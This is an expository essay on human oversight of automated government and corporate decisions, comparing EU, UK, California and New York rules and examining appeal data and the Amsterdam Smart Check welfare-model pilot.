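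Suppose the city dismissed its caseworkers and let the software refuse all 500 flagged claims without using sensitive data. In the EU, it would first need a law authorising this. In Britain, data protection law would let it go ahead if it informed claimants and reviewed cases on request. If one in five of the 380 people with valid claims asked for a review, and every review was correct, 76 would get their money and 304 would not. People who are ill, afraid or unable to understand an official letter are likely to be among the 304.

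The British safeguards also don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved, even if a model strongly influences that person. Huq proposes to fill this gap with an older rule, which requires officials to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside council to introduce comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for its grammar schools in time. Teachers had threatened not to help, but the courts held that the order was unlawful because he had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

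Huq argues that this duty should also cover a tool's suitability and reliability, and that officials should inquire further the more they rely on it. The city would then need to know that 76% of flags are wrong before treating a flag as a reason to refuse anyone. At the DWP, reviewers don't see the risk rating, so they can hardly rely on it. But the duty would fall on the department, because it relies on the model to choose whose payment to delay.

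The argument makes sense, but claimants may find it hard to use in court. Judges mostly let the authority decide what to investigate, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can work, because information about a tool becomes essential when an official relies heavily on the tool. A claimant would still have to find out that the official had used one.

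### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator has written one of the most precise definitions of human involvement. From 1 January 2027, businesses must follow its rules on significant automated decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the business must generally warn people in advance and let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human.

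The definition is easier to apply than the word "meaningful" because an inspector can check each part separately. It covers businesses but not public agencies, so it doesn't apply to a benefits office in California. A business can avoid the other duties by training and equipping its reviewers. That is useful if the reviewers improve the decisions, but the rule doesn't require the business to measure whether they do.

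The table compares the four approaches and applies them to the caseworker who refused the cleaner, as if each law covered the city.

| Law | When the person acts | What the person needs | The cleaner's caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or on request under an exception | Authority, competence and all relevant data, according to regulators | Has authority but lacks the payroll record |
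| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use | Ability to interpret, override and stop it, with training and support | Can override, but his screen doesn't let him interpret the flag |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Before the decision, or on request afterwards | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers may define further | Unclear |
| California | Before the decision | Ability to interpret the output, review of other relevant information, authority | Fails the first two parts |

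All four depend on someone with authority over the individual case, and none sets a minimum time for reviewing each file or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A court can see from a job description that a caseworker is allowed to release payments, but it needs test results to know whether he notices false matches.

### Proof that oversight works

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, asks for such evidence before an agency uses a system. Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight sets of policy guidance, and ten documents on two controversial kinds of risk tool, one of which the Allegheny hotline uses. The documents take three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Some stress that officials may depart from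 a system's output. Others require "meaningful" human input, as Washington State does for facial recognition.

According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies expect of them. Green finds that these policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to junior staff.

His reading of the research is somewhat too bleak. The Allegheny workers corrected many scores that were too low, and about one in ten of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than the tool. But these exceptions support his main point, because the other judges would also satisfy a law that only requires a person to be involved.

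Green proposes a two-stage process instead of simply trusting human reviewers. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, it would have to publish the justification for public review and get the public's approval through a democratic process before using the system.

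The city could meet part of the first requirement. Suppose it ran a trial using claims with known answers, and caseworkers released 330 of 380 proper claims and refused 108 of 120 improper ones. The city would then have good evidence for reviewing refusals. But because the hold takes effect before anyone looks at the claim, the city would have no such evidence for it and would have to remove it or defend it in public.

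In its 2025 guidance, the EDPS agrees with much of Green's diagnosis. It warns deployers not to use human oversight to excuse a defective system, and notes that a system can do harm before anyone intervenes, for example when police search someone whom software has misidentified. It calls oversight "effective" only if the oversight tangibly improves outcomes. An organisation can't know whether its oversight meets this definition without measuring results, so the guidance arguably leads to Green's first stage.

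The two differ on the remedy. The guidance concentrates on reviewers' working conditions, including secure jobs, fair pay, enough time and freedom from punishment for overriding the system. It also recommends that organisations presume the system is making the decisions when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is Durham police, whose officers formally made the decisions but frequently followed a tool that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending. This presumption resembles the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, but the guidance expressly offers no legal interpretation, so an organisation can't rely on it to show compliance with Article 22.

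Green's plan is the stronger safeguard against a bad system, because good working conditions don't help a reviewer who has to apply a bad rule. The guidance is more useful once a system is running. Managers can prepare well for a trial and then cut the time reviewers get for each file, and a trial of a few weeks is too short to detect the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. To deal with both problems, approval could expire after a year unless the city repeats the test with its current caseworkers and their usual workload.

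In a public review, reviewers also need the power to change or block a system. The EDPS describes how England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, when students could not sit exams. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Under Green's second stage, reviewers could have refused approval before any student received a grade.

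## Appeal records: what happens when people challenge decisions

Few agencies ask for the public's approval before they use a system, so most people can object only after a decision has gone against them. An appeal gives some control to the person with the strongest reason to use it, who often knows facts the system lacks.

### What a working appeal needs

| Step | What the cleaner needs | How it can fail |
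|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter that arrives in time and explains how to appeal | The letter goes to an old address |
| Reasons | The fact that led to the refusal | The letter mentions only "a discrepancy" |
| Access to the data | The payroll record, and how the city matched it to her | The supplier calls the record confidential |
| A reviewer with power | Someone who can weigh new evidence and reverse the refusal | The reviewer reruns the same match |
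| Suspension of the harm | Payments that continue until the appeal ends | She wins after losing her flat |
| A route back to the rule | A report of the result to the analyst | Only the cleaner hears about it |

Small losses at each step of an appeal add up. Suppose the city wrongly refuses money to 50 people each month, and notice, reasons, access and the reviewer each work for 80% of the people who reach that step. About 20 people (41%) get their money and 30 don't. Unless successful appeals can change the rule that caused the error, they help only the people who appealed, as happened under Robodebt.

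Continuing to pay people while they appeal costs money, because some appeal against correct refusals. The city refuses 158 claims a month, of which 108 are improper. If everyone appealed and the city kept paying for a month, it would lose £54,000 on improper claims, using the earlier figure of £500 each. It would also spare 50 households the harm of a wrongful refusal, valued at £1,000 each, or £50,000 in total. The policy would therefore roughly break even, and it would do better if people with improper claims appealed less often.

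### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is US public health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 2024, 33 million people got their cover through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the plans. These insurers require approval in advance, called prior authorisation, for some care, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

The health research organisation KFF analyses the insurers' reports to the government. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. Results varied widely between companies. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals, while Centene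 reversed 95.5% of the refusals its members appealed.

Newer figures cover only the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 these insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. KFF calculated the two years' figures differently, so they don't show that first decisions improved. Insurers didn't have to publish how many refusals people appealed in 2025.

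Some insurers use AI to review requests. The figures don't separate automated refusals from those that staff made, so nobody can tell from them whether software makes more mistakes than people. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or refuse using technology such as AI.

### What an 80% overturn rate means

In 2024, people appealed 115 of every 1,000 refusals and won 93 of those appeals. That is about four in five, but the rate can't be applied to all refusals because nobody re-examined the other 885. In the table, every reversal counts as a corrected mistake, and every refusal the insurer upheld counts as right.

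| Share of the 885 unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 93 |
| 10% | About 182 |
| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | 807 |

The overturn rate would probably be lower if every refusal were appealed, since doctors have more reason to appeal when the patient clearly qualifies. The rate also leaves out approvals. Insurers approved more than nine in ten requests in full, and the refusals they reversed made up about 0.7% of all requests.

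A random sample of unappealed refusals would narrow the range. If independent doctors examined 200 of them and found 20 mistakes, probably between 6% and 14% of the 885 would be mistakes. Including the 93 successful appeals would bring the share of all refusals that were wrong to about 15% to 22%.

In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

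In 2019 as a whole, people appealed 7.5% of refusals and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those, or just over 6% of all refusals. If that week was typical and every reversal corrected a mistake, appeals fixed about half of the wrongful refusals. They may have fixed fewer, because a doctor sometimes wins by sending a document missing from the original request, in which case the first refusal may have followed the rules.

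A high overturn rate can also be a sign of a good appeal process. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This doesn't happen in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, or in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces. As KFF notes, the inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may make Medicare Advantage insurers re-examine their refusals more carefully.

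### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. They can complain to the platform or go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the law's first two years. The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

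This total doesn't separate posts removed by software from those removed by moderators, so it isn't an error rate for automated moderation. The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from relying on software alone to make them.

Far fewer disputes reach the independent bodies. They reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to Creatives Unite's *DSA*. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reports that from April 2025 to March 2026 it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. It disagreed in 52% of cases about removed content and 63% of cases about potentially harmful content left up.

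When a platform wrongly leaves up a threatening post, the person it threatens has a reason to complain, so complaints can expose the error. In the city, nobody appeals a payment they received by mistake, so appeals there don't reveal those errors. Appeals can catch missed cases only if somebody notices the harm and has a right to object.

Reviewers often can't see the content they are supposed to review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports many "default decisions", in which the centre finds for the user because the platform hasn't supplied the content. These decisions show only that the platform didn't cooperate, so counting them as moderation errors would inflate the error rate. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. According to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, platforms fail to provide the relevant post in the vast majority of these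 disputes.

Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that, in an earlier period, the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports YouTube's reply that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. Privacy is a fair concern, but users can't get an independent review until the two sides agree on a safe way to share the content.

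Platforms can also fall short at the earlier steps. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), focused its 2025 investigations on inadequate systems for reporting content, explaining decisions and handling complaints.

It is less clear whether complaints change the rules. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of moderation decisions under their own terms and conditions, so most users were disputing how a company had applied its own rules. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, discusses feedback loops and stronger incentives for platforms to take part. Two of the researchers work for a dispute body, which would benefit from more cooperation, but the platforms' missing content supports their case.

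### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults who can't support themselves. It pays R370 (about US$23) a month to about 8 million people. Software vets each application using fixed checks. It looks for the applicant in government databases, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checks with banks how much money the applicant received that month.

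An applicant with more than R624 in deposits fails the bank check, whatever the money was for. Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her sister to buy school shoes for the sister's children. The software counts this as her income and rejects her.

She could appeal online to a tribunal of outside professionals with the power to reverse the decision, but the regulations barred any evidence she hadn't given the agency when she applied. The application form let her upload only what it asked for, so she couldn't send a letter from her sister, and the tribunal lacked the evidence it needed to rule in her favor.

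The government approved about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals in one financial year, according to the Graaff-Reinet Advertiser's *Sassa turns down over 98%* (2024). The article puts the success rate at around 2%, but its own figures work out to about 1%. In The Citizen's *SRD grant*, the official in charge of appeals credits better data validation with detecting and excluding many applicants.

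The 1% success rate mostly shows that reviewing the same data again gives the same answer. It offers little reassurance that the decisions were correct, because the tribunal doesn't look at new evidence. A 2021 report that the claimants cited in court suggested that outdated records had led the agency to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate predates the current regulations, but it is hard to reconcile with an appeal process that finds almost no mistakes.

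The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations themselves in court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court ruled largely in their favour. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, declared the database checks, the bank checks, the online-only application and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. The judge also limited "income" to money people receive regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude the sister's R700.

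The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow, and argued that a wider one would deal with wrongful exclusions. Twala replied that the long delay between an application and an appeal would still harm applicants. This is a strong answer because people need the grant for food, and it explains why the judge struck down the checks as well as the limits on appeals.

The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the main arguments. The government's lawyers said that the online system reaches 15 million people a month, which staff could never do by hand, and that rejected applicants can correct their records in the database. The claimants' lawyer said that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, and called this "a massive red flag".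 The court reserved its judgment. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the government was still waiting for the ruling on 25 November.

Software could keep approving the clear cases while people examined disputed ones, so better evidence on appeal would not require staff to process 15 million applications by hand. But a million appeals a month would still overwhelm most tribunals, so the agency would first have to issue fewer doubtful rejections. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) likewise holds that automated decisions aren't inherently unlawful but need monitoring.

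### What people mean by contestability

South African officials treated an appeal as a second check of the same records, while claimants wanted someone to hear their explanation. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) found a similar disagreement in Australia. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, they studied responses from people and organisations to the government's proposed AI ethics framework, which included contestability as a principle. Respondents disagreed about what contestability required, but generally saw it as protection for individuals, much like the right to challenge a human official's decision.

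People who write appeals often want more than that. In an online experiment on social media moderation, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) found that none of the appeal designs they tested made people see the decision as fairer, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to question the goal of moderation, the use of automation or the system's consistency. An agonistic design would welcome such objections, but a reviewer who can only restore a post can't act on them. The experiment measured people's perceptions, so appeals that didn't improve those could still correct mistakes.

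### Who has to do the work

The most serious objection to relying on appeals is that they give the most work to the people least able to do it. Someone who has just lost their income must understand an official letter, find evidence and meet a deadline. South Africa's rules also required a phone and an internet connection. The government suggested that rural applicants could borrow a smartphone from a relative or their chief, which Twala dismissed as irrelevant. The appeal judges in the later hearing also asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or digital skills, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*.

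The Medicare figures are consistent with this objection but don't prove it. Some patients who didn't appeal may have accepted that the insurer was right or chosen another treatment, while others may have been too ill to appeal. A survey of a random sample of them could show how common each reason was.

Institutions can take over some of the work of challenging decisions. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a refusal on appeal, it automatically sends the case to an independent reviewer, but somebody has to make the first appeal. Random checks can find mistakes even in the cases of people who never complained.

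The city could also use one person's successful appeal to correct the same error in other cases. If false payroll matches cause the same share of wrongful refusals as of wrongful flags, about eight of the 50 people wrongly refused each month are refused for the same reason as the cleaner. When she wins, the analyst could search for every other refusal based only on a matching name and birthday, and caseworkers could reopen those files so that the other seven people get their money without having to appeal.

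## Studies of control before a system is put into use

Reopening eight files after the cleaner wins her appeal helps eight people, but they have already gone without money. Officials could have prevented this by finding the fault before launch. Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to find faults in a welfare model before putting it into use, and gave journalists enough material to show which checks made a difference.

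### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the person's home. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. They also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

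The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not on gender, nationality or age. Officials then had to decide what "unbiased" meant. The figures in the table describe the first version of the model and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

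| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. That choice has a cost, because

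share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

If the model flags one group more often, the second and fourth measures can't both be equal across groups. If the city cut the non-Dutch figure from 17.7% to 13.7% without changing how often the model flagged each group, only 26% of non-Dutch flags would be wrong, compared with 40% of Dutch ones.

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

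The data scientists then reweighted the training data. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among past applications that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among those that hadn't. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups, but men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

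The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. Officials had first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and dropped age and several other variables in response to its comments. In March 2022, before the first bias test, the council asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that the model threatened claimants' fundamental rights and that scoring everyone was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued anyway. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input" on the design, a description that omits its request to abandon the project.

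In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than officials intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, so the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The evidence of poor performance was stronger than the evidence of bias against women. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% gap would then mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. Distinguishing a real gap of that size from chance would take about 7,000 applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to run it for another 12 months, which would have provided roughly that many. But a longer pilot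 would also have led to more needless investigations, and the model had shown no advantage over the caseworkers.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because of the live pilot, which gave him evidence while he could still act on it. The reweighted model had passed the earlier bias test, so without a pilot it would probably have gone into regular use. The claimants' council changed the design but had no power to stop the project. City councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, but he still had to answer to them. He told them that a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it.

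None of these tests covered the project's goal. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't search for people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. That question can't be answered by testing for bias, and the city had spent years on the project by the time councillors could ask it.

### Why agencies cancel systems

Amsterdam stopped before the model went into regular use, but many agencies stop only afterwards. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Agencies dropped three during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition.

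A system could have several reasons for its cancellation, so the figures below add up to more than 61.

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
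| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

Of the 31 systems cancelled after use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had received critical or investigative media coverage. Robodebt and MiDAS are on the list.

These numbers can't show how cancellation usually happens. Redden and colleagues asked experts for examples and searched media reports and public documents, so they were most likely to find systems that had caused public controversy. A data team that drops a model after a bad test may leave no public record. Early cancellations are therefore probably much more common than three in 61, and media coverage probably matters less than the table suggests. The list also omits systems that survived similar criticism. If journalists had investigated 200 systems that are still running as well as the 24 that were cancelled, media pressure would look much weaker.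 Some of the bans may not have been pre-emptive, because police forces could already have tried facial recognition through outside companies.

The study does give examples of outside testing that led an agency to stop. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked independent researchers to evaluate a burglary-forecasting system it was trying out, and used their findings when it decided not to continue. The Dutch town of Nissewaard, which isn't one of the study's detailed cases, was already using a welfare-fraud algorithm when the research institute TNO found that the same input could produce different results, a fault that a reviewer who saw each file only once could not have noticed. The town then dropped the algorithm, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

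### A disclosure law that employers can step around

New York City has tried to make employers test their hiring software. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

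For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell University students, so other parts of the job market may differ. Researchers later found more reports, and Gerchick (2025) analyses 44 that were public by early November 2024.

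The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a written test, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the score no longer outweighs the interview, so the same software needs no audit.

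Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them and don't have to publish that decision. So an applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

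Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. The audits report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 allows any ratio, but publishing a low one could lead to a lawsuit that costs far more than the fine of up to $1,500 a day for not publishing. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In related interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. So the published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general.

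Even a published audit may cover too little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an auditor must test the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the software alone would miss racial bias in how people use the scores, which Green and Chen found in their experiments.

The city relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Timko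 and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why it gets so few complaints. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but that is a weak defence because the law's design hides such evidence. *Null Compliance* holds that the law does not let the department investigate proactively, while the comptroller concluded that it does. Either way, the city could fix much of this problem by amending the law to make employers list every hiring tool they use in a central register and, for any tool they think the law doesn't cover, explain why. An inspector could then check a random sample of the explanations.

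### Registers and impact assessments

Governments' registers of their own systems have similar gaps. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 national government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these, about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. The organisations had left more than half of their systems without a risk assessment, and the auditors saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk. The register was less incomplete than the 5% figure suggests, because 167 of the systems were experimental and, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes, not every system had to be registered.

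The register had grown to 675 entries by 1 January 2025, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer. Ministries promised to add their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. The entries include simpler algorithms as well as AI, so the ratio of 675 to 433 is meaningless. In August 2025 the cabinet still considered progress insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

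An entry in an algorithm register can also be misleading. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as *Researchworthiness*, on a page last changed in September 2025. The page marks the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and fairer on almost every sensitive characteristic. It omits the pilot results that contradicted both claims.

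New York's city government also relies on its agencies to report their own tools. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported in August that the city still had no complete inventory. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to assess these tools and take complaints from the public, was due by June. By August the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing about the office's work.

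Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a decision system, and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The number of published assessments can't be used to work out what share of federal systems they cover, because the directive originally exempted systems that departments had bought or built before April 2020. The Dutch auditors noticed an incentive to choose a low level, and Canadian departments have the same incentive because they answer the questions themselves.

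### Reach, cost and reversibility

The table compares a decision made before launch with the review of a single case, using figures from Amsterdam and from the city with 10,000 claims.

| | Decision before launch | Review of a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Every claim, including those nobody opens | One claim |
| Cost | High and early: about €535,000 for Smart Check | £40 a file, or £20,000 a month for as long as the system runs |
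| Reversibility | Easy at first, harder once staff and contracts depend on the system | A refusal is easy to reverse, but an eviction isn't |

Control before launch affects more people than later control, so a mistake at that stage also harms more people. Its cost matters most to small councils. Amsterdam could spread the cost of testing across about 35,000 welfare recipients, but a town with 500 could not justify spending half a million euros. The town might rely on a larger city's results instead, but these might not apply there, since Smart Check performed differently in two periods even within Amsterdam.

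The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) warns that withdrawing an algorithm can also create risks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Amsterdam's decision to cancel Smart Check was reasonable, since the model had proved no better than caseworkers, but it returned the work to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured and not corrected.

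### Can designers foresee how a system will be used?

Critics of upstream control can object that designers don't know what will happen once real staff and applicants use a system. Smart Check is good evidence for this objection. A careful team tested it for bias and corrected what they found, but the system then showed the opposite bias in live use. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal.

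But the team could have foreseen that the model would flag too many people, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks that raising the threshold would easily have fixed this. The claimants' council also foresaw discrimination, though not which groups it would affect. Officials sometimes go ahead with a system despite information that should have stopped them, as Robodebt's managers did.

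A city can look for harms that nobody can predict by treating the launch as a test, as Dewey recommended for policies in general. It could first record the model's flags for a year without acting on them, while caseworkers screen applications as usual. This would give Amsterdam its 7,000 applications without any extra home visits. It would not show how staff respond to the flags, so the city would then have to run a small live pilot, with officials deciding in advance which results would end it.

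No pilot lasts long enough to catch every change in how a system is used. Two years after launch, a manager in the example city might start using the fraud scores to decide which households get help with rent arrears, a use nobody tested. The council could approve the model for one use only and require a new test for any other. Someone would also have to check what staff do with the scores, because the supplier wouldn't see the change and the households wouldn't know a score existed.
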